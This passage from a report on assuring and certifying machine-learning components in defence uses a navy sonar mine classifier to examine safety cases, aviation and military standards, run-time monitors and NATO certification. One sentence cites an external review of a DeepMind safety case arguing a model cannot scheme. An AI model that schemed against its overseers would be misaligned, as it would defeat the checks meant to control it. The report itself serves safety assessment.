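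Assurance 2.0 would have made the Nimrod's open risks hard to miss, and somebody would have had to justify the claim that every serious hazard was under control. It still might not have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, because a team that thinks the aircraft is "safe anyway" can fill in a side condition as carelessly as any other form. The method works only if someone with enough time and independence looks for the faults.

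### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Surprisingly little research has examined the value of safety cases. Habli and colleagues, who work at York and support the use of safety cases, call the evidence for their value "poor". The main study they found drew on published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Companies rarely publish their cases, and managers don't want to pay for the same assurance work twice so that researchers can compare methods.

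The few experiments mostly address narrower questions. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the choice of notation affects the structure of the argument. That could help in choosing a notation, but it doesn't show whether reviewers make better decisions, and no published experiment appears to have shown that they do.

Researchers could run a fairly cheap experiment to test whether assurance cases help reviewers find flaws. They could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a classifier, presented to one group as a set of test reports and to the other as an assurance case, with a serious flaw hidden in both versions. Comparing the share of reviewers in each group who found the flaw would be more informative than another survey of opinions.

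For now, the best evidence about explicit doubts, or defeaters, comes from interviews. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners, whom they recruited through their professional networks. All 19 used some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. One participant's organisation had written safety cases for several releases of a product before it first searched for defeaters. That search found about 25 new problems, of which roughly 12 were hard to fix. This is encouraging, but it is one organisation's account, without a comparison group.

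Participants also found it hard to know when to stop looking for doubts. Some disagreed about whether to leave resolved doubts in the final document, since they show that the team did the work but may alarm outsiders. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form that records each doubt, its severity, who raised it, the response and any remaining risk or disagreement. Such a form would have given the sailor's report about deep gravel a permanent place in the sonar case. Many published papers present part of a case without mentioning any defeaters, according to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025).

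Reviewers can also reach different conclusions from the same case. Nine of the 19 people interviewed by Diemert and colleagues raised this concern. Thirteen had a negative opinion of methods that express confidence as a number, and one of them asked whom to trust when two people supply very different figures.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, heard the same worry at a workshop with industry and safety experts. Ideally, every auditor would reach the same verdict on a case, but the process Adler and Klaes examined specifies how to assess a case, not when to accept it. Auditing a case for a learned component also takes expertise in safety and data science, and few people have both. Suppliers may withhold details to protect their intellectual property, which makes it harder to find counterarguments.

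According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a reviewer who does get the details may still struggle to piece together the reasoning, because authors sometimes assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. Experienced reviewers can still find many problems. In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reported an incomplete top claim and unresolved defeaters in a Google DeepMind case.

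The navy can reduce disagreement between auditors by setting pass marks before the trial. Two auditors who read the sonar case should agree on whether the classifier missed a mine. They may still disagree about whether the trial sites were a fair sample of the waters the navy has to clear, and no formula will settle that. The navy should have both auditors record their reasons so that the person who accepts the risk can see where they differ.

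### British practice and an American proposal

Habli and colleagues note that in the UK, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before the authorities will approve them. Engineers working under Def Stan 00-056 are therefore used to writing safety arguments, and AMLAS extends that practice to learned components. The US already has separate processes for testing, safety, cyber security and ethics, but each produces its own reports. In 2025, Kapusta and colleagues proposed organising all this evidence around a single claim, based on their definition of assurance, that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk.

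The framework has three phases. In the "prepare" phase, a programme describes the need and the system, breaks the main claim into smaller ones and decides what evidence each requires. It also chooses who will review the case and plans how to monitor the system in service. The navy would set its 299-mine rule in this phase, ideally before a supplier had a classifier to defend.

In the "establish" phase, the programme assesses the system, fixes any problems it finds, checks that the fixes worked and submits the case for review. It repeats these steps until the stakeholders accept the case. In the "maintain" phase, the programme monitors the system, investigates incidents and reassesses the system after major changes. Retraining the sonar classifier could send the programme back to an earlier phase.

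The American claim is broader than a traditional safety claim, and this suits the mine-hunting vessel. Because the vessel has no crew, an engineer who considered only its own safety might treat a missed mine as poor performance rather than a lethal hazard to the ship that follows. The American claim covers both intended outcomes and unacceptable risks, so it includes a missed mine however the engineer classifies it. Reusing the same evidence for several offices could also save the developer from repeating tests.

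The proposal doesn't set acceptable levels of performance or risk, prescribe methods or assign particular roles. Kapusta and colleagues expect programmes to take these from their own organisations, and acknowledge that practical use will require more detail. This flexibility makes the framework easier to fit around existing rules, but developers establish the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, so a developer could choose criteria that are easy to meet. After the Nimrod, the Pentagon should be wary of that arrangement. It could require the future users and the person who will accept the risk to agree the criteria before the developer produces any results.

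## Safety standards and certificates for machine learning

A published standard could stop a developer from choosing its own criteria, because someone else would have written them before the product existed. A customer could also ask for a certificate instead of judging every assurance case from scratch. But most of the standards needed to do this for learned components are still drafts.

### What a certificate depends on

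A standard is useful for certification only if its requirements are specific enough for a test or inspection to determine whether a product meets them. Developers also need an accepted means of compliance, which is an agreed way to show that a product meets the requirements. Someone must also have the authority and expertise to issue and withdraw certificates.

Civil aviation has an established way to certify ordinary software. European and American rules require that any failure that could destroy an airliner be extremely improbable. Regulators accept DO-178C, an industry standard for airborne software, as a way to show that software is good enough, and they issue the certificate themselves. A manufacturer may use another method if it persuades the regulator that the method is just as good.

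The sonar classifier has a testable requirement, but the navy wrote it for one vessel, and no regulator has agreed how a supplier should show compliance. The Ministry of Defence also keeps no list of approved systems for the navy to consult, because the ministry judges compliance with its AI policy by how a team delivers a system rather than by what the system does.

### Why DO-178C does not fit a neural network

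DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. At levels A to C, developers must trace requirements to code and back, and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that runs during tests of the requirements. At level C, every statement must run at least once. At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If some code never runs, a test or requirement is missing, or the code does something that nobody asked for.

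This check reveals almost nothing about a neural network, the type of model most likely to classify sonar pictures. A typical network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs *x* by learned numbers *w*, adds another learned number *b*, and replaces any negative result with zero:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The code repeats this calculation for every unit, so one picture of empty seabed runs every statement. Some of the sums will be negative and others positive, so the same picture also tests both outcomes of the "max". The testers could report complete coverage without showing the classifier a mine.

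They could instead record which units output zero and which output a positive number, and count the distinct patterns. But even 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

DO-178C still works for the code around the learned parameters. A developer can use it to show that the vessel's onboard computer runs the classifier correctly and on time, but not that the classifier can find mines.

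In 2021, SAE International, which writes aerospace standards, published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis that set out to explain why existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for AI. The same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", which shifts attention from the code to the data and the training process. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), the agency saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on data it has not seen.

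### What the defence standards require

Def Stan 00-056, the British standard for the safety of whole systems, requires a contractor to manage safety throughout a project, keep a hazard log and deliver a safety case. It mostly sets goals and leaves the contractor to choose and justify the methods. Def Stan 00-055 covers programmable elements, including software, and lets contractors use recognised civil standards if they address any gaps. Neither standard appears to contain a method written for machine learning. A contractor can propose one, such as AMLAS, but the navy has to decide whether it is adequate.

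The US system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012. It requires a programme to identify hazards, rate their severity and probability, reduce the risks, verify the reductions and obtain formal acceptance of the remaining risk. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only its definitions and general requirements are mandatory, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*. A programme manager who wants a particular analysis therefore has to write it into the contract.

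MIL-STD-882E rates software by how much control it has over a hazard, because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate. This rating and the severity of the possible mishap together determine how much analysis the software needs. If a classifier used to detect sea mines misses one, a ship could sink, so the severity is catastrophic. If the classifier only informs a decision that does not depend on it, the programme must analyse the requirements and architecture and carry out in-depth safety tests. If nothing else would prevent the mishap when the classifier fails, the programme must also analyse the detailed design and the code.

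The stricter rating fits the mine-hunting vessel better, because the operator no longer looks at objects that the classifier has not flagged. But the extra work that rating requires includes reading the code, which is one of the least informative ways to examine a neural network.

A speaker at a 2023 conference of NDIA, an American defence industry association, said that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. A year later, another NDIA presentation described a group from across the armed services that was updating the requirements and considering whether standards from outside government would meet the Pentagon's needs. The revision does not appear to be out, since a US Air Force safety supplement from May 2026 still refers to MIL-STD-882E. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence acquisition, programmes must still assess hazards from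 AI and autonomy as part of the ordinary safety process. They have no agreed method for doing so, although the US Department of Defense's *UxS Precepts 2021* (2023), safety guidance for unmanned systems, includes a section on safe machine learning.

### The standards in progress

The table shows the main civil standards and rules as of early December 2026. NATO is working on its own certification standard.

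| Standard or rule | What it covers | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Models trained on labelled examples and then fixed, in aircraft and air traffic systems | Learning after deployment, reinforcement learning, the two highest safety levels, security and human factors | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them | Reinforcement learning, generative AI and rules for particular parts of aviation | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
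| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in safety-related functions, and conventional functions that guard AI | Rules for particular industries, which come from other standards | In development |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Other uses | Published in December 2024 |

ARP6983 comes closest to replacing DO-178C's missing chain of evidence. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing it jointly with SAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to establish industry best practice for developing aeronautical products with AI. The draft treats the model and its data processing as a single unit, called a "machine learning constituent". Engineers use conventional methods down to the unit's boundary and apply requirements for data quality, training and performance inside it.

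In a presentation of SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee described safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds and accepting some level of error. This fits the navy's 1-in-100 limit. But the committee has limited the first edition to level C and below because the technology is new and uncertain. Level C covers failures that would, for example, noticeably increase a crew's workload. If the navy used the draft for its vessel, it would probably not cover the classifier, because missing a mine could kill people.

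The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December as the target. Reports on security and human factors are due the same day, and an analysis of reinforcement learning and a set of worked examples are due in June 2027. Even if the standard appears on time, developers will at first have to apply it without the examples.

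In the draft, the committee regards an installed model as software that either qualifies or does not, so a model that kept learning after deployment would no longer be the one an assessor had approved. Retraining in a laboratory raises a similar problem. With ordinary software, assessors can concentrate on what changed and what it affects. Retraining a classifier may change nearly all its learned parameters, so assessors often cannot identify an unchanged part for which the old evidence clearly still holds. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) call for defence to move towards incremental certification, but they expect the work of demonstrating it to take place between 2027 and 2029.

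EASA, unlike SAE and EUROCAE, has regulatory authority. Its November 2025 proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, and a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. As of September 2026, the agency had not yet published its responses to comments on the first proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The November proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported. In June 2026, the agency released a draft concept paper that addresses reinforcement learning and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). The paper is non-binding guidance on a possible approach.

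In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) also suggested a sensible rule for AI tools that help to produce or check other systems. Under this rule, a tool may not need approval if someone independently verifies all its output, but it does need approval if people rely on the output unchecked. Suppose the navy's supplier uses an AI tool to label 100,000 sonar pictures and an analyst checks only 500 of them. The supplier would have to qualify the tool to a level that matched the risk.

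These civil rules and standards do not bind a navy, because the EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes and EASA regulates civil aviation. Military authorities could adopt the civil methods, but they would have to add tests against enemy attacks, which the first edition of ARP6983 leaves out.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 has a broader scope and builds on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that describes methods and risks. The new specification would turn that material into requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that protect people from AI, and AI used to design safety functions. Engineers would use it alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body. Its British counterpart, BSI, lists general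 material on how security threats affect safety. The comment period on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. The series does not appear to have been published since.

Carmakers are further ahead. ISO (2024) has published a specification for AI in road vehicles, which works with two older standards, one on faults in electronics and one on the limits of sensors and functions. It adds a step in which engineers assign safety requirements specifically to the AI system, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous* (2026) found the ISO specification the most comprehensive on machine-learning risks, but concluded that the available standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

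Military aircraft have their own airworthiness criteria. The US published a new edition of its handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May 2026 after three years of work, according to a post by lesliehenry1 (2026), *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*. The handbook separates the checks required before flight testing from those that can follow. This could help with learned components, since an experimental aircraft with tight limits and a pilot aboard needs less evidence than one in regular service.

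### Handing over to a simpler controller

The limit at level C is less restrictive than it looks, because aviation engineers can divide a function between parts. If a failure of the whole function would be catastrophic, one part may still be at level C, provided that an independent part at level A protects against the same failure. Run-time assurance applies this idea to learned components. On the mine-hunting vessel, engineers could use it for the steering as follows:

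1. They define what the vessel must never do, such as come within a set distance of a charted rock.
2. They build a backup controller that slows the vessel and holds it in position. It is simple enough to verify by conventional methods.
3. They calculate the positions and speeds from which the backup can still prevent a collision.
4. While the learned component steers, a monitor repeatedly checks whether the vessel would still be recoverable at the next check, whatever the learned component did in the meantime.
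5. If the answer is no, the monitor gives control to the backup.

The calculation for the rock is simple. Let *v* be the highest speed the vessel could reach before the backup takes over, *t* the longest delay before it starts to slow down, *a* the rate at which it slows, and *e* the largest error in its estimate of the distance. The backup must take over at a distance of at least:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

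At 4 metres a second, the distance is 12 metres for the delay of 3 seconds, 80 metres for stopping at a deceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared, and 10 metres for error, or 102 metres in total.

The proof starts with the vessel in a recoverable position, meaning one from which the backup can save it. The learned component keeps control only if the vessel will still be recoverable at the next check, so the vessel is never in an unrecoverable position. The main attraction of the method is that nobody has to understand the neural network or show that it steers well.

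The proof depends on its numbers being right. If weed on the propeller halves the deceleration, the vessel needs 160 metres to slow down instead of 80, and a takeover at 102 metres comes too late. The monitor also cannot protect the vessel from a rock missing from the chart. It needs its own reliable information, because if it gets the vessel's position from the same neural network that steers, one mistake could make both fail.

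The proof also does not show that the vessel is useful. Suppose the monitor checks once a second and wrongly takes over in 1 check out of 10,000. On a ten-hour mission with 36,000 checks, the vessel would stop needlessly three or four times. If engineers respond by loosening the limits, they have to redo the proof.

The US Air Force has used a similar approach to protect human pilots. Its F-16s carry a system that predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored map of the terrain and takes over if the pilot is about to hit the ground. The system works without identifying why the pilot has made a mistake, just as the vessel's monitor works without identifying why the neural network has.

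### What the X-62A flights showed

The best-known flight tests of learned control used the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. DARPA and the Air Force let machine-learning agents fly it on 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off, and the aircraft could return to its conventional controls automatically when it neared set limits. DARPA reported in 2024 that the pilots never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights.

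The flights showed that a team can test learned control in fast, close manoeuvres without first proving the software safe in every situation. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the campaign, a pace that ordinary certification would hardly allow. It could work this quickly because the pilots and the conventional controls protected the aircraft.

The results are much weaker evidence of what would happen without a pilot. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and none had needed an intervention, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that no more than about 13 per cent of flights need one. The software kept changing, so the flights do not support even that figure for the final version. In real combat, an enemy would not follow the training rules that kept the two aircraft apart.

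### Where there is nothing to hand over to

Run-time assurance works best when engineers can define danger using measurable quantities, such as distance and speed, and when a safe action exists. Neither condition holds for the sonar classifier. A monitor that could tell when the classifier had missed a mine would have to be better at detecting mines, and the navy should then use it as the classifier instead.

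A monitor can still catch some errors. It might detect that the seabed looks unlike the training data, or that the classifier flagged an object on one pass but not on the next. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks an AI system against a safety specification and records violations, so that developers can improve the model or the specification. The paper argues that such a monitor could count as an independent safety mechanism under the carmakers' functional safety standard, which requires evidence that the mechanism detects enough failures.

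Showing that a monitor catches rare errors takes a lot of test data. Suppose a supplier claims that its monitor catches 90 per cent of the mines its classifier misses. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the monitor would have to catch all of 29 independent misses. If the classifier misses 1 mine in 100, the supplier would need to test it on about 2,900 mines to get that many misses. The supplier could instead use mines that an older classifier missed, but the new one may make different mistakes.

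Other military systems have a fallback that is itself dangerous. A warship might use a learned component to tell incoming missiles from decoys. If a monitor switches that component off during an attack, the simpler method that takes over may be worse at finding the missile. The navy has to compare the risk of trusting the learned component with the risk of doing without it, and it needs test results for both.

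### Who is competent to judge

Even a finished standard needs assessors who understand it. Slides from DSIAC's webinar on US Army aviation, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), list the Army's loss of "corporate" knowledge among the difficulties, along with policies that lack detailed guidance.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, has studied whether private firms could supply more of this expertise and what holds the market back (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*). According to techUK's summary of the findings, *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, skills gaps, unclear regulatory guidance and a lack of long-term funding hold back the supply of assurance. Confusion about what is on offer and barriers to sharing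 information deter customers. The report's lessons for other sectors include spelling out requirements for each sector, training the people involved and setting up certification schemes for assurance providers.

Certifying assessors could help a navy avoid incompetent ones, but the requirements for passing an assessment should be set first, because without them even competent assessors can disagree.

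## NATO's certification standard and acceptance between allies

Allied navies often clear mines together, so a ship's crew may depend on a classifier that their own country has never assessed. Suppose two navies each clear half of a channel, with 20 mines in each half. If both classifiers miss 1 mine in 100, and the results are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that the whole channel is clear. If the second navy's classifier actually misses 5 in 100, the chance drops to 29 per cent. The first navy can't learn this from its own trial, which tested only its own classifier.

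The second ally may have good reasons to withhold its evidence. Its recordings of enemy mines may be secret, its supplier may treat the model as a trade secret, and a list of the mines that the classifier missed would be very useful to an enemy. A common standard could let the first navy rely on a certificate without seeing all the evidence behind it. NATO began work on such a standard in 2023 but does not appear to have published it.

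### From principles to a standard

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, committed the alliance and its members to six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability, the principle closest to assurance, calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing and assurance within them throughout a system's life. Because the testing may follow "NATO and/or national certification procedures", two allies can both meet the principle while setting different thresholds for passing.

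In October 2022, defence ministers approved a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each member nominates one person, who may come from government, academia, industry or civil society. In the founding document, NATO made developing a certification standard one of the board's main tasks. When the board first met in February 2023, NATO (2023) expected to complete the standard by the end of the year.

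That date passed without a published standard. In May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), by an adviser at NATO headquarters, listed the alliance's main policies on AI and data but did not include a certification standard. The board was still developing the standard that November. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, a web page updated on 9 November 2026, gives a start date for work on the standard but no completion date. NATO may have a draft or an internal version, but without a public text, suppliers can't design products to meet the standard and outsiders can't tell who, if anyone, uses it.

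The board plans a process standard, which would govern how a team works rather than how well its product performs. It might require the team to record where its data came from and have the model tested independently. Such a standard can cover very different systems, from sonar classifiers to language models. But two navies could both meet it even if one's classifier missed 1 mine in 100 and the other's missed 5, so an ally would need performance figures alongside the certificate.

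The founding document also tells the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. That is reasonable, but critics can use it to argue against any demanding test.

### What binds NATO and what binds its members

NATO's own bodies will have to comply with the standard once the board issues it. Meanwhile, the people who run NATO's AI projects periodically assess their own compliance with the six principles. Self-assessment may catch oversights, but it leaves the judgement to people who usually want the project to go ahead.

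Member states may use the board's tools if they wish. NATO could give the standard more force through a standardisation agreement, or STANAG, which becomes national practice in several steps:

1. Experts from the member states draft the agreement.
2. Each government decides whether to ratify it, and may attach reservations about parts that it will not apply.
3. NATO formally publishes the agreement once enough members have ratified it.
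4. Each country that ratified it writes the requirements into its own rules and contracts.

The last step can take years. In the UK it might mean amending a defence standard or JSP 936, then citing the new requirement in contracts, because suppliers are bound by their contracts and not by the STANAG. An ally that wanted to rely on another's certificate would therefore need to check whether the other country had ratified the agreement, what it had excluded and whether it had put the rest into practice. No STANAG on certifying responsible AI appears to be public.

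NATO has more leverage over countries that want to connect to its networks. Its digital strategy from January 2026 advises members to follow its digital principles, but the principles become mandatory when members join the shared networks used for NATO-led operations (NATO, 2026). The main purpose is to make sure that national systems can work together. For the mine-hunting vessel, this would help the classifier's flags reach an allied ship in a form that its computers can read, but it would not show that the flags were right.

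### Shared test sites and the innovation badge

NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 and at first released only an official summary with few details (Breaking Defense, 2024). In the public version, NATO aims to create the main elements of an alliance-wide TEVV system for AI and to recommend good practice in testing and certification. It acknowledges that it first needs to understand better which laboratories, skilled testers and certification bodies already exist.

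The system is to draw on test centres linked to DIANA, a NATO agency that helps companies develop new technology for defence. DIANA's network grew to 182 test centres in 28 countries in March 2024, but it supports many kinds of technology, so some of these centres may not be able to test a learned component. NATO also has a Science and Technology Organization, with a network of more than 6,000 scientists. Its research can give testers better methods, but each country still decides which equipment to approve.

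The next plan, the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, was mainly about speed. Allied leaders endorsed it in June 2025, and it set a general goal of bringing new products into service within 24 months, including no more than 12 months for testing and integration (NATO, 2025). The plan encourages but does not require allies to recognise one another's certification standards. It also lets participating countries buy a product that another ally has chosen through a competition, without holding their own. This saves procurement work, but a product chosen for one country's waters, for example, may not suit another's.

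The NATO Innovation Badge is the plan's most practical step towards shared evidence. UK Defence Journal (2026) described it as a quality mark, not a certificate, awarded after tests at one of NATO's innovation ranges. It applies first to counter-drone equipment, with or without AI. A system receives a score from one to ten for each use, such as protecting a convoy or a border. Observers from the other ranges attend the tests, so that a score from Latvia means the same as one from Italy. The Latvian range held its first test campaign in March 2026, according to ASDNews (2026).

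Separate scores for each use are much more helpful to a buyer than a single pass mark, but the buyer also needs to know how many tests produced them. Two systems might get the same score even if one stopped all 20 drones in its trial and the other stopped all 200. Under the zero-failure rule, the first result would support only a claim that the system lets through fewer than about 14 per cent of drones, while the second would lower that figure to about 1.5 per cent.

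The badge applies to the configuration that NATO tested, and a significant change to that configuration reduces the badge's validity. In the spring and summer of 2026, officials were still negotiating with member states over which changes would count as significant. Retraining a recognition model should probably count.

The journal's editor, Allison, reported that the first badges would follow a test campaign in September 2026. No award appears to have been announced since. On 5 November, NATO (2026) launched a marketplace for counter-drone technology. Cazalet (2026) reported in *Procurement in one day* that it opened with 16 systems from five companies, each matched to one or more of four scenarios. In one scenario, the system must protect a convoy up to 300 metres long moving at up to 50 kilometres an hour. This is a good start on defining an operating domain, but a buyer would also want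 limits on weather, jamming and drone type.

### The purchase of Maven

NATO's most prominent AI purchase came before any of these badges. Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines military data to help with intelligence, targeting and planning. NATO's version uses several kinds of AI, including large language models. NATO's communications agency (NCIA) completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after outlining the requirement, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). In mid-April the agency expected the alliance's operational command to start using Maven within 30 days.

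In its 2021 strategy, NATO promised "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI. The agency's announcement says commanders will be able to use the AI "safely and securely", but it mentions no tests, risk assessment or involvement by the review board. No such assessment of Maven appears to be public. NATO may well have done one in secret, and it would normally check the security of any system that handles classified data. But a security check covers whether an enemy can get at the data, and Maven's users also need to know how often it misidentifies a target.

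The best public evidence is Maven's record elsewhere. *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (Rozouvan, 2025) reports that NATO bought the system without a competition, and that a representative of its military headquarters said Maven was already "active and proven" in nine member countries. Use in real operations can expose faults that laboratory tests miss. However, the representative's statement did not include error rates or the conditions of use, and NATO bought a customised version. A reviewer of an assurance case would ask how far results from the other versions applied to this one.

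NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at a 2025 exercise where allies check that their systems work together. An official told Rozouvan that Maven would not be officially tested alongside other systems there for technical reasons. The official hoped for deeper involvement in 2026.

Six months is extremely fast for such a purchase. In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), the analyst Sylvia said that buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years, by which time it is often out of date. NATO therefore had a reason to hurry, but the speed makes it more important to know which checks it shortened or skipped, and whether it did them later. After NATO installed Maven at two headquarters, Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He wanted AI to support decisions under clear constraints. In August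 2025, the Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which directs NATO exercises, was training selected staff to use the system.

Allies have since made different choices. Poland signed its own contract for Maven in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. According to Seyfferth (2026), in *Palantir versichert Europa*, Germany's armed forces do not use the software, although Palantir says that neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's system. If correct, that assurance addresses one risk of depending on a foreign supplier, but not errors in the system's output.

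Future buyers may cite NATO's purchase, just as NATO cited the nine countries. This could make the evidence look stronger than it is. If each buyer decides partly on the basis of earlier purchases, ten purchases may be backed by little more test evidence than one.

### What one ally can accept from another

Because the UK requires foreign AI to satisfy UK policy, a NATO badge or certificate could support the Responsible AI Senior Officer's judgement but not replace it. The UK wouldn't have to repeat good tests, which would waste a great deal of money if all 32 NATO countries did so, but it would have to decide whether the tests cover its own questions. This is slower than automatic acceptance.

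Allies also now have less reason to assume that they all apply the same principles. In late 2024 the Pentagon was preparing interactive guides to responsible AI that would cover work with allies, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*. According to *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, European governments had assumed that AI-enabled weapons from the US would follow the principles agreed in NATO, but US policy now puts more weight on speed and rejects many regulatory constraints. A NATO official told Allison that the US strongly supports the alliance's innovation plans, which is consistent with that policy because the plans are largely about adopting technology faster.

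Sharing detailed results would save more work than sharing a certificate. Suppose an ally wants to use the navy's mine-hunting vessel on gravel and mud. Without earlier results, it would need to test the classifier on 299 mines on each type of seabed. The navy has already tested 299 on gravel, so if the ally accepts those results, it needs to test only the 299 on mud. To accept them, it must see the results for each type of seabed, the sites and types of mine, and proof that the vessel carries the same version of the classifier. A certificate stating only that the classifier "meets its requirement" would not reduce the number of tests the ally needs.

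The ally could also run the classifier as a sealed program on its own recordings. The ally would not see the model's learned parameters or training data, and the navy would not see the ally's recordings. The recordings would have to be new, in case the supplier had trained the classifier on the old ones. The navy would still take a risk, because anyone who can run the classifier thousands of times can search for mines it misses. The navy could reduce that risk by limiting the number of runs and keeping a log of them.

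NATO has done some useful groundwork for this. Its first Data Strategy, published in 2025, covers shared access to AI models while allies keep control of their data, according to Seawaves (2025). That August, NATO (2025) published a framework with common measures of data quality, such as accuracy, completeness and timeliness. An ally could use these to describe its secret recordings without handing them over. *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV*, a proposed set of practices for governments, recommends publishing, where security allows, the criteria that determine how rigorous tests must be. It also recommends testing a system again before each move to a different operational environment, which would apply whenever an ally took the vessel to new waters.

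The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries cooperate on defence, published a white paper on trustworthy military AI in 2025. The paper is guidance, and the agency has no power to certify a country's AI. The agency's membership also differs from NATO's because it includes all 27 EU states, four of which are outside the alliance, but not the UK or the US.

The agency's work on military aircraft may be a better model for mutual acceptance. National airworthiness authorities wrote common requirements in a forum the agency hosts, and each country then adopts them in its own regulations. The authorities also agreed on a procedure for examining one another with a standard set of questions before deciding which of each other's approvals to accept. An authority can then trust a foreign approval without inspecting every aircraft again, because it has checked how the other authority works.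 To apply this to learned components, each country would need a competent authority for AI, and those authorities would first have to agree on what evidence is enough.

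## Contracts, updates and monitoring in service

A navy can repeat a test, or let an ally repeat it, only if its contract allows this. Suppose a year after the mine-hunting vessel enters service, the supplier offers a new version of the classifier and promises it is better. The navy could check by replaying the recordings from its 598-mine trial, but it must have the right to use those recordings and run both versions. It also has to know what the supplier changed.

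| What the navy needs | What it could not do otherwise |
|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Check that no trial recordings slipped into training, or hire another firm to retrain the classifier |
| The model's learned numbers | Run the old and new versions side by side, or carry on if the supplier goes bankrupt |
| Test recordings | Repeat the trial |
| Recordings made in service | Investigate a missed mine |
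| Installation settings | Rebuild the exact system that took the trial |
| Notice of changes | Know that its trial results no longer apply |

A buyer sees less of how a system is developed when a supplier builds it. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, warns that the system may then fall short of the legal, security and performance requirements for high-stakes national security work.

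### What British rules ask of suppliers

The UK Ministry of Defence requires as much confidence in AI that it buys as in AI that it builds. Its teams must make suppliers demonstrate their competence. For a safety-related model, this means having suitable people, processes and experience, and providing evidence for the safety argument. Most developers build on software and data from elsewhere, so a supplier must also argue convincingly that these do not undermine confidence in the result. If the evidence is insufficient, the ministry's team may have to supply what is missing.

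The rules on contract terms are less strict. Teams "should" consider long-term access to data, algorithms and models, and settle who owns these and the tests. They should also check whether foreign export controls could stop the ministry from modifying or operating the AI.

Leniency here is odd, because some compulsory rules depend on that access. For instance, before anyone reuses or retrains a model, the person who owns the risk must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and operating domain. A navy that did not secure this information in the contract may be unable to comply, and it has little bargaining power once the vessel is in service.

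### Gaps in the standard terms

British defence contracts draw on standard conditions called DEFCONs. According to CSIS, the conditions on intellectual property and technical data suit patents, designs and documents but were not designed for training data, learned parameters or installation settings. A fast lane for software and AI, open since April 2026, aims to award contracts in three months, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took 6.5 years on average. Teams therefore have less time to negotiate special terms, and they may be unable to add them later. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that public procurement rules often limit changes after the award.

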